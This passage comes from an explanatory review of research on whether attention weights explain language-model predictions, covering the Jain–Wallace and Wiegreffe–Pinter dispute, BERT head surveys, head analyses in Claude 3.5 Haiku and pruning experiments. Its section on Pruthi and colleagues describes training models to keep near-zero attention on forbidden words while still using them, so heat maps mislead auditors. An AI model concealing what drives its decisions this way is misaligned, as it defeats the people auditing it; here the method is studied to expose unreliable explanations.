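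Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven two-class tasks, including judging film reviews and finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries. They also used question answering and SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights showed importance, the weights should rank words in roughly the same order as two other measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much deleting the word changes the prediction.

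"Attention is not Explanation" compared the ranking of words by attention weight with two other rankings, one based on gradients and one based on leave-one-out, which measures how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For the BiLSTMs, the average correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out, depending on the dataset and class. When the BiLSTM was replaced with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

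The effect of changing the encoder is more informative than the low correlations. The attention layer worked the same way with both encoders, but in the BiLSTM each weight applied to a vector that could contain information from any word in the text. As in BERT, this mixing can make a weight a poor measure of the importance of the word shown in the heat map.

A low τ can also come from noise, because τ counts every pair of words and an arbitrary order among irrelevant words lowers it. Jain and Wallace accept that the top few words might agree better. But the same noise should have affected the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two agreed with each other considerably better on every dataset except SNLI. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises a more basic objection from Neely and colleagues (2021), that testing for agreement assumes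 one of the methods is nearly right. Neely and colleagues found little agreement among a range of established methods.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

One of Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention heat map highlighted the word "waste". They found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead and also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. The heat map was therefore misleading if read as showing that the review came out negative because the model attended to "waste".

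"Attention is not Explanation" ran a shuffling test and an adversarial test on every dataset. The shuffling test kept the word vectors fixed, reassigned the weights at random 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the prediction. The adversarial test searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The paper measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most 0.69. Many texts had alternative weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum, including texts in which one word had originally received a very high weight.

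Discharge summaries that the model classified as diabetic were an exception, because moving the attention weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these documents are very strong evidence of the diagnosis.

Shuffling the attention weights makes little difference when every word has a similar score sₜ. Suppose the BiLSTM has spread the evidence for its prediction through the whole review, so that every word's vector scores about −4.6. Any set of weights then gives an average of about −4.6 and a probability of 0.01. Now suppose the evidence is only in the vector for "waste", which scores −9.2 and gets half the attention, while ten neutral words scoring 0 share the rest equally. The probability is again 0.01, but swapping the weight of "waste" with that of a neutral word raises it to 0.39. Shuffling therefore tests how widely the encoder has spread the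 evidence as well as how much the attention matters.

There is evidence that BiLSTMs spread information across their word vectors. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found that all the words had roughly the same influence on the prediction, according to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), training LSTMs to keep their word vectors more distinct made predictions much more sensitive to shuffling the attention weights.

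### Removing the items with the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an easier standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews. They removed vectors by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1, then checked whether the predicted class changed.

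In models whose last attention layer weighted whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in about 84–90% of documents, neither removal changed the chosen class, even though the layer typically had ten or fewer sentences to weight. This is partly because documents repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences.

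Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, in several orders, until the predicted class changed. Removing the highest-weighted items first took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ranking items by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order took fewer removals than the weight order on more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it took fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it took more.

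The gradient has an advantage here because, unlike the weight, it reflects whether an item's vector supports the winning class. Multiplying the weight by the gradient often did slightly better than using the gradient alone. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) and *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) both include this product among their methods and credit it to Serrano and Smith.

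The results again depended on the encoder. When a recurrent encoder fed an attention layer over single words, the researchers often had to remove a very large share of the text before the predicted class changed. They had to remove far less with a convolutional encoder, which mixes only neighbouring words, and even less with no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention weights were about as good a guide as the gradients, or better. Dropping the recurrent encoder reduced these single-layer models' accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points.

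### Why the weights cannot be swapped freely

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but rejected the conclusion drawn from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the word vectors, using parameters trained together with the encoder and the final layer. Replacing the weights by hand removes their link to the rest of the model, and that link was the reason for treating them as an explanation.

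Jain and Wallace also had a lot of freedom in their search for alternative weights. For an IMDB review of average length, 179 words, they could adjust 179 weights to reproduce one number, and they ran a new search for each review. They showed that the final layer would give the same answer with other weights, but not that any single trained model would produce such weights across a whole dataset.

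Which side is right depends on the claim. Changing the weights by hand fairly tests whether this model's prediction depended on them, and for "waste" it didn't. But the alternative heat map isn't an equally good account of what the model did, because the model never computed it. *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), a joint look back at the dispute, recounts a reply to the objection. The reply was that several valid causes can exist, but the question is whether attention shows which one the model used.

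Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. First, they trained BiLSTMs with every attention weight fixed to the same value. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets because they argued that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it. One of them, in which the task is to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, had also produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations. The other had correlations much like those for film reviews, so unnecessary attention can't account for all the disagreement.

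*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) gives another reason to doubt that explanation. On hospital notes, an LSTM with attention scored about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale at ranking patients by risk than an LSTM without it. Yet the attention weights had a correlation of only 0.24 to 0.49 with gradients, and changing the weights barely affected most predictions. Because the baseline had no attention at all, some of the gain may have come simply from averaging over the whole note.

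For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST, a set of short film-review excerpts. They varied widely on discharge summaries for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights found there less remarkable.

In the third test, the researchers checked whether the weights would help a much simpler model, which processes each word without access to its neighbours and combines the results using fixed weights taken from elsewhere. The table gives F1 scores for the BiLSTM and the simpler model. The last column uses weights from the fourth test, in which the researchers trained a whole BiLSTM to produce different weights.

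| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. The BiLSTM's weights therefore tend to be higher for words that are informative on their own.

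In the fourth test, the adversary learned to match the predictions ŷ_b of an ordinary model while moving its attention α_a away from that model's attention α_b, by minimising

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the attention weights, and λ sets how much the KL term counts. This method addresses the objection to hand-made weights because one set of parameters has to produce the alternatives for every text. The method largely succeeded. On IMDB, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905. On diabetes, divergence reached 0.646, but F1 fell to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though less easy than the text-by-text search had suggested.

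The simple model performed poorly with the adversary's weights on every task except anemia, where those weights had stayed closer to the originals. The weights probably failed because a BiLSTM's vector for an uninformative word can still contain the information needed to predict the label, whereas the simple model receives only the word itself. The ordinary weights thus contain information about which words go with which label, but this does not show that the BiLSTM's prediction depended on those words.

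### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered someone who wants a heat map to mislead an auditor. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as "he" and "she", and added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − total attention on forbidden words)

The penalty is zero when those words get no attention and grows without limit as they approach all of it.

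In one task, the label was the gender of a biography's subject, defined by the pronouns in the text. A BiLSTM was 100% accurate with the pronouns and 63.3% without them. It normally gave the pronouns 96.8% of its attention. After training with the penalty, it gave them less than a millionth of one percent and was still 100% accurate. The method also worked on BERT, even when the penalty applied to whichever head attended most to the forbidden words. It failed for the smaller models on film reviews with an unrelated sentence added, because penalizing attention to the review also lowered accuracy.

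Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models avoided the penalty while still using the pronouns. The BiLSTM moved information from the pronouns into neighbouring words' vectors before the attention layer, so it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly when the researchers set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero. A model with no encoder couldn't move information between words, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50%. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, so that even a tiny weight added enough to the sum.

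Three graduate students then looked at biographies highlighted according to the attention weights of BiLSTMs that classified people as physicians or surgeons. Gender was a useful clue in the training data. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. They rated how well the highlighting captured what drove the predictions at 3.00 out of 4 for ordinary attention and 2.67 for manipulated attention.

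There were only three judges. The gender words also added only about three percentage points of accuracy on this task, so "no influence" may have been the correct answer for many individual biographies. The gender-identification result doesn't have this weakness. It shows that a near-zero weight on a word is not evidence that the model ignored the word, at least when whoever trained the model had a reason to hide that the model used it. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a mismatch between the attention weights and the words a model uses.

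### One text or two

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that the critics had mostly tested the wrong tasks, those with a single text as input. In these tasks, the BiLSTM's attention layer has no outside query and scores each vector by a fixed rule, so they regard it as a gate that strengthens some vectors and weakens others. When a task has two texts, the weights on one depend on the other, as when a question determines which part of an article matters.

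They trained models with uniform weights, and separately shuffled the weights of ordinarily trained models. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, where they are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation:

| Task | Learned weights | Trained with uniform weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (one text) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
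| Yelp reviews (one text) | 66.7 | 66.2 | 58.9 |
| SNLI (two texts) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| CNN question answering (two texts) | 63.4 | 32.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi30k translation | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.6 |

The design of the models accounts for part of this large contrast. SNLI has three possible answers, so 33.9% is about what guessing would achieve. In the basic two-text model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the final layer receives only a weighted sum of vectors from the first text, so the second text can affect the answer only by changing the weights. With uniform weights, the second text has no effect, even though the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

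This makes the weights necessary, but it doesn't show that the word with the highest weight mattered most. Jain and Wallace found a correlation of only 0.20 between attention and gradients on CNN question answering, compared with 0.37 on IMDB. Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to reverse a sequence while giving the correct source token only 0.01% of its attention. It was 99.8% accurate, compared with 88.1% with uniform weights, so the model benefited from its attention even though the heat map no longer showed the correct alignment. The same training reduced performance more in translation, lowering the BLEU score from 24.4 to 20.6.

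Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. The raters found the original weights meaningful for 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of examples from bAbI, a set of simple question-answering tasks. Shuffling the weights reduced the film-review model's accuracy from 91% to 84% and the bAbI model's from 98% to 24%. The film-review weights therefore usually looked plausible to people, even though the model's predictions depended little on them.

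### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The insensitivity to shuffling doesn't carry over to transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in successive layers of BERT, performance fell substantially, even on tasks with a single input text. Each token in a transformer has its own query, so the comparison with a fixed gate no longer applies. But shuffling several layers disrupts most of the model's computation, so this test shows only that BERT's performance depends on its attention weights. It doesn't show that the largest weights mark the most important words.

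The problems with labels and hidden information also apply to transformers. Their layers mix information from different words, much as BiLSTMs mix it along the text, and different attention weights can give the same output. BERT has also been trained to put little attention on forbidden words while still using them to make predictions.

With transformers, researchers also have to choose which attention weights to examine. A BiLSTM classifier has one weight per word, but Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters computes 160,000 sets of weights on a text of 100 tokens, from 40 layers of 40 heads. Researchers working on BERT often used only the last layer's attention from the classification token, averaged over heads, but this leaves out the information that earlier layers moved between tokens.

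Few of the early experiments involved models that generate text, as Dangal and Shakya point out. They and other researchers have since tested language models by redirecting their attention. Raw weights were weak in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal tests, and combining weights across layers may partly make up for this. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score tokens by how consistently they receive the most attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to that of more complex methods, with 22% less graphics memory and 30% less delay.

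### What the dispute settled

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why anyone should use attention to rank words. Gradients and deletion tests trace a word's effect through the whole model, whereas attention weights describe only one step. Computing a gradient takes just one extra line of code. These methods have faults too, since deleting a word can produce text unlike anything in training, and a list of word scores explains little. But for ranking words, attention's only obvious advantage is that it takes slightly less computation.

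Bibal and colleagues found that researchers still disagreed in 2022 about what alternative weights prove, and had no accepted way to measure faithfulness. Human judges can assess only whether an explanation is plausible, and the gradient-based methods that researchers use as a reference can mislead. Studies were also hard to compare because they used different tasks and models.

By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe, who had been on opposite sides of the debate, agreed that both of their search procedures had found alternative weights and that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They judged attention in transformers "no longer very useful for instance-level explanations" (explanations of single predictions), but still important for understanding mechanisms.

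The experiments therefore showed that a word's attention weight in a recurrent classifier doesn't establish whether the prediction depended on that word.

The classifier experiments provide almost no evidence about what individual heads do, because most of the models had only one attention distribution to study. The dispute was mainly about explanations of single decisions, which Bibal and colleagues distinguish from explanations of a model's general behaviour. They name only a few studies of general behaviour that examined models with many heads, including one on BERT and one on GPT-2. Those studies found heads that specialised in particular grammatical relations.

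## Surveys of attention heads over many texts

Researchers can also collect a head's attention patterns on many texts and look for what they have in common, without trying to explain any single prediction. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues did this for all 144 heads of BERT's base model. They knew of Jain and Wallace's results, but their aim was to find out what the model had learned from its training text. If a head had learned a grammatical relation, they counted that as a finding even if the model didn't always use the head.

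Clark and colleagues started with 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Some heads in the lowest layers spread their attention so widely that a single word rarely got more than 10%. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the separator token. Comparing one head's attention across many words helped to explain why. The head attended from direct objects to their verbs, but from words that weren't nouns it mostly attended to the separator. This was part of their evidence that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply.

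### Grammatical relations in BERT

In a dependency analysis of a sentence, every word except one has a parent, the word it depends on. In "she read the book", for example, "book" is the direct object of "read", and "the" is the determiner of "book". Clark and colleagues tested each of BERT's attention heads on newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated in this way. For each word, they counted the other word to which the head gave the most attention as its predicted parent, ignoring BERT's special tokens.

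A head can score well on such a test just by attending to a neighbouring word, because many related words in English are next to each other. So the researchers compared each head with the best fixed rule, such as "always guess the next word". The table gives percentages of correct guesses.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
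| Object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The best head for nouns that modify other nouns scored almost as high as the best head for objects of prepositions, but a rule that always picks the next word matched the first head's score. One head in the fourth layer scored highest for adjectives, modifying nouns and auxiliary verbs. All three usually come just before the word they depend on, so the head may follow one loose rule that covers them all but has no name in the linguists' scheme.

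Another head did well at coreference, which means linking expressions that refer to the same thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a simple rule-based system. For ordinary noun phrases, the head was right 58% of the time and matching the main word was right 40% of the time, so the head was doing more than finding repeated words.

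Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on the large version of BERT, which has 384 heads, and on RoBERTa, a variant trained for longer on more text. In large BERT, the best head for direct objects scored 86.4%, against 40.5% for a fixed rule. A copy of BERT with random weights scored 12.9%, so the specialised heads were a product of training. For adjectives, the best head again scored only slightly higher than the fixed rule.

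Htut and colleagues also tested whether any single head could parse a whole sentence. They treated a head's weights as the strengths of possible links between words and built the tree with the greatest total strength. The best trees were only slightly more accurate than a baseline that links each word to its neighbour, even though the researchers gave their method the root word of each sentence, which the baseline didn't use.

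Specialisation probably explains much of this failure. A tree needs a link for every word, but the head that connects objects to verbs puts most of its attention on the separator for other kinds of words. Because the method leaves out the separator, it has to pick links for those words from the small weights that remain.

Combining heads works much better than using them singly. Clark and colleagues trained a small parser on the attention weights of all 144 heads, and it found the correct parent for 61% of words. Adding standard word vectors raised this to 77%, while a parser with word vectors and distances but no attention reached 58%. Clark and colleagues concluded that BERT's internal vectors contain little more grammatical information than its attention patterns do. Htut and colleagues concluded that attention weights may reveal little of the grammatical information in BERT. The two conclusions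 are compatible because the second concerns single heads rather than a trained combination. The trained parser shows that the information is present across the heads, but not that BERT's later layers combine it in the same way.

Researchers still use this kind of measure. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models on datasets of different sizes and found that heads tracking grammar appeared abruptly once the dataset was large enough. They also mathematically analysed a much simpler attention model and found that, with too little data and weak regularisation, its heads differed only because they fit noise in the training sample. Heads with distinct patterns therefore don't always have distinct useful functions.

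### Sorting patterns by shape

Another way to survey heads is to classify the shapes in their heat maps. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, described five:

- vertical stripes, mainly from attention to special tokens
- diagonals, from attention to the previous or next token
- a mixture of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where tokens attend within their own sentence
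- everything else, which they called heterogeneous

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention heat maps by hand and trained an image classifier to label the rest. Depending on the task, 32% to 61% of the maps were heterogeneous, meaning irregular. They treat this as an upper limit on the share that could contain linguistic structure beyond adjacency and separators, since an irregular map needn't mean anything. But a regular map can also follow grammar. When they looked for heads that link verbs to subjects, the candidates all had diagonal patterns, and in English they couldn't tell such a head from one that attends to a neighbouring word.

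To get around this, the study used 473 short sentences in which two words linked by meaning were at least two tokens apart. In "He was becoming agitated", for instance, "agitated" describes an emotion and "he" is the person who feels it. Two of the 144 heads attended between such words noticeably more than the others did, with average peak weights of about 0.2.

More recent surveys have automated the sorting. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a vision model on heat maps from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, and clustered the patterns each head produced on Java code. Some shapes recurred across many heads, including nested squares that the researchers hadn't seen described before. The squares didn't appear when the input was random tokens, so they depend on something in the code. Some heads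 produced many kinds of pattern, especially in the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter model.

The clusters also helped predict whether StarCoder2's next completion would be correct, with an accuracy of 55% to 70% depending on the task. Half of the examples were correct completions, so guessing would score about 50%. The patterns therefore contain some information about errors, but very little on many tasks. Katzy and colleagues say their method finds patterns but doesn't explain the mechanisms behind them.

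Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, described attention heads with code instead of named shapes. They gave a language model a summary of each head's patterns on simple children's stories and had it write a Python program to reproduce them from the text alone. They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern, with 100% being a perfect match. The best program for each head scored an average of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. BERT's heads were harder to fit.

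A program can overlap closely with a head's attention pattern without capturing what the head does when it's active. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and uses the remaining 0.1 to pick out something meaningful, a program that always attends to the first token would score 0.9 / 1.1, or about 82%, while missing the meaningful part. Many of the well-fitted heads in GPT-2 did attend mainly to the first token. Hayes and colleagues also report that the best program for a GPT-2 head was almost always one written for a different head, which suggests that the measure favours generic programs.

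### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The BERT studies mostly began with a list of relations and searched for heads that matched, whereas *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) began with the heads. Its tool shows where a head attends across a large sample of ordinary text, and researchers can type in new sentences to test a guess. It can also break attention scores down by feature, as Kamath and colleagues had done. Luger and colleagues used the tool on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

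#### An induction head that matches rhymes

In a poem, one induction head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head needs an earlier copy of the current word, and "gleam" hadn't appeared before. Luger and colleagues found that the head was matching sounds. At "gleam", the query contained a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and at the line break, the key contained a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break into the prediction, as in ordinary induction.

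Other induction heads in the model matched words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The usual search for induction heads misses such cases because it measures attention to the token that followed an exact earlier copy of the current token. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a much larger collection, covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Users can search it for induction heads by a precomputed score, but the same problem limits what they will find.

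#### A line-width head with three behaviours

Earlier research on how the model breaks lines found a head in an early layer that attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model measure line width. On ordinary text, the same head also attended between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in "1776".

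Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head's three behaviours are unrelated, because its queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for each one. They chose this head for how cleanly its behaviours separated, so it doesn't show how common such heads are.

Even the simplest of these behaviours had an exception that only a systematic test could reveal. Both the examples and the features behind the scores suggested a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, so the rule was right for 987 of the 1,000 years.

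#### An answer-selection head that stays vague

One head in the middle layers had been labelled for its behavior on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its letter. But none of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions, and its attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what those texts had in common. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud without clusters.

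The features were more informative. In quizzes, sentiment-labelling tasks and conversations between two speakers, the head seemed to match content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce that content. Each kind of text used different features, but the head's key matrix brought them close together. The year features in the line-width head, by contrast, had nearest neighbours that were all about years.

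Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description of it precise enough to check against every text.

#### A head that attends to the city that does not belong

Another middle-layer head attended between places, people and sports teams with no obvious pattern. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. The researchers therefore suspected that it attends to things that *don't* belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all of them are in a particular country, although one isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

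The vectors suggest that the head lowers the scores of a country's own cities, although a heat map of these sentences makes it look as if the head searches for the foreign city. With the averages subtracted, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and of about zero with the keys of other cities. Because the weights must sum to 1, lowering the scores of the country's own cities sends more attention to whatever remains. Luger and colleagues call this *same-set suppression*. When they returned to ordinary text, many examples didn't clearly fit it, and they think it is only part of what the head does with places.

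### How "Ivory" came to attend to "a"

One of those examples looked meaningless. From "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head put 0.87 of its attention on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Luger and colleagues worked out what had happened:

1. The text describes a trip to Zambia, and mentions Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit organisation, before the phrase about the laugh.
2. At "a", a head in an earlier layer attends back to "chikumbuso" and writes Zambia features into the residual stream.
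3. At "Ivory", the residual stream contains a feature for Ivory Coast.
4. The same-set head compares the two positions. The Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key make the largest contribution to the score, so "a" receives most of the attention.

So the head was comparing a country with information about a different country, and the word "a" was irrelevant to the comparison. To test this, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, and the median was 0.27 with the 51 other African countries.

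The low scores for Zambia and Lusaka are good evidence for suppression within a set. But half of the other countries scored 0.27 or less, so being a different country doesn't explain why Ivory Coast reached 0.87. Something else about that name or its fit with the text must have raised the score.

This is an example of the mixing across layers that Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT. The routing claim was correct, but the word "a" did not indicate what information its position held. Attention patterns helped later, once Luger and colleagues suspected that information about Zambia had reached "a" from elsewhere. They found its source by searching for a head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso".

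The mixing of information between positions may also explain why heads in the middle layers are harder to read. Luger and colleagues found that token-level patterns are usually clearer in early layers, where less mixing has happened. Hayes and colleagues, however, found that GPT-2's early layers were generally harder to reproduce with programs. The two studies measured different things. A person can recognise three simple behaviours in one head more easily than a single program can reproduce the head's whole pattern. A program also gets a high score for reproducing an idle head, even though a person would learn nothing from that head.

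### Labels that hold only for one task

Surveys are good at showing that a label is too narrow. Researchers who study only line breaks will see a line-width head and have no evidence that it also joins the parts of words. Repeating the study on similar texts won't expose the problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles to heads using inputs from a single task, because a head's role depends on the kind of text. When the researchers drew new inputs from that task, 77–87% of heads received the same label. The labels are therefore fairly reliable for that task, but this result doesn't show what the heads do on other kinds of text.

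Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object to naming heads at all. They argue that the growing list of separate labels hides how heads relate to one another and poorly describes heads with several roles. They propose describing each head by the main directions in its weight matrices, so that similar heads sit close together in a continuous space. This description depends less on the choice of texts, but it still covers one head at a time, and Wen and colleagues had shown that a single component can be a poor guide to what a model computes.

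Some computations may be spread across several heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the correct computation is known. Individual heads could look uninterpretable even though together they carried out that computation precisely. Luger and colleagues suspect that language models also spread behaviours across heads, but they know of no confirmed example. If they are right, a survey that examines heads one by one could miss such a behaviour.

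### Whether a behaviour matters to the model

A survey can turn a vague impression into a testable hypothesis, as the 185 sentences about cities did. But those sentences tested what controls the head's attention, and the model might have given the same answers without the head. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling either of the two BERT heads they had linked to meaning didn't reduce accuracy on any of the tasks they tried. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) likewise reports heads that attend strongly to the words needed to resolve an ambiguity but aren't crucial for resolving it.

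Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested the grammatical heads more directly in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* They took four heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had identified because they attend from verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is…", they forced all four to attend to "window". On a scale from 0 (the model treats "window" as the subject) to 1 (it treats "woman" as the subject), the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. The heads do track subjects, but GPT-2 can evidently identify the subject in other ways too.

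## Intervention tests: removing heads and redirecting attention

When Timkey and Linzen forced four of GPT-2's subject-tracking heads to attend to the wrong noun, the model still mostly treated the right noun as the subject. Similar experiments have had much clearer results, some supporting the use of attention patterns as evidence and some undermining it. In most of them, researchers chose heads or tokens based on where attention went, changed something, and checked whether the output changed as the pattern suggested it would.

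Removing any large group of heads can damage a model, so these tests need a control. Researchers usually remove the same number of randomly chosen heads, preferably from the same layers.

The method of removal matters too. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) describes setting a head's attention weights to zero after the softmax, so the head outputs zero. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes replacing all of a head's scores with a large negative constant before the softmax, so that the weights approach zero. But the softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, however negative the scores are, so the head outputs the average of all the value vectors, which may be uninformative but isn't zero.

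### Pruning a translation model

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained transformers to translate from English and examined the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They first ranked the heads by relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and gives each component a share of the credit. They then looked at the attention patterns of the highest-ranked heads and found three roles:

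- positional heads, which gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time
- syntactic heads, which picked out a grammatical relation clearly more often than the best positional rule
- a rare-word head in the first layer, which attended to the least frequent words in the sentence

To find out which heads the model needed, they multiplied each head's output by a gate gᵢ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

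L = L_translation + λ Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

A larger λ closes more gates. The researchers froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it couldn't take over the roles of the pruned heads. On a standard English–Russian dataset, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On subtitles, which are simpler, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

Pruning removed the heads with recognisable roles last. When 17 heads remained, every role still had at least one head. With further pruning, some positional heads began to track grammar as well, so the roles seem to have mattered more than the particular heads. Because the encoder kept training during pruning, the experiment shows how many heads the model could learn to do without. The original model might have performed worse if that many had been removed at once.

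This result depended only partly on attention patterns, since relevance propagation had already identified the important heads. Voita and colleagues also checked a measure based on attention alone, the average size of a head's largest weight, and it agreed fairly well with relevance. The clear exception was the rare-word head, which was the most relevant head in the first layer but had a low average, so a search for sharp patterns alone would have missed it.

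*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests why so many heads can be removed. In its simplified mathematical model, a layer needs roughly one head for each relevant feature of the data. The surplus heads still have to attend somewhere, so their heat maps show attention to irrelevant tokens. However, surplus heads may help during training. When Voita and colleagues pruned heads in both the encoder and the decoder, their smallest model scored 28.90 BLEU, while a model trained from scratch with the same few heads scored 28.41. The full model scored 29.6.

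### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, because they have more context to draw on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads produce most of this improvement, which they measured as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens.

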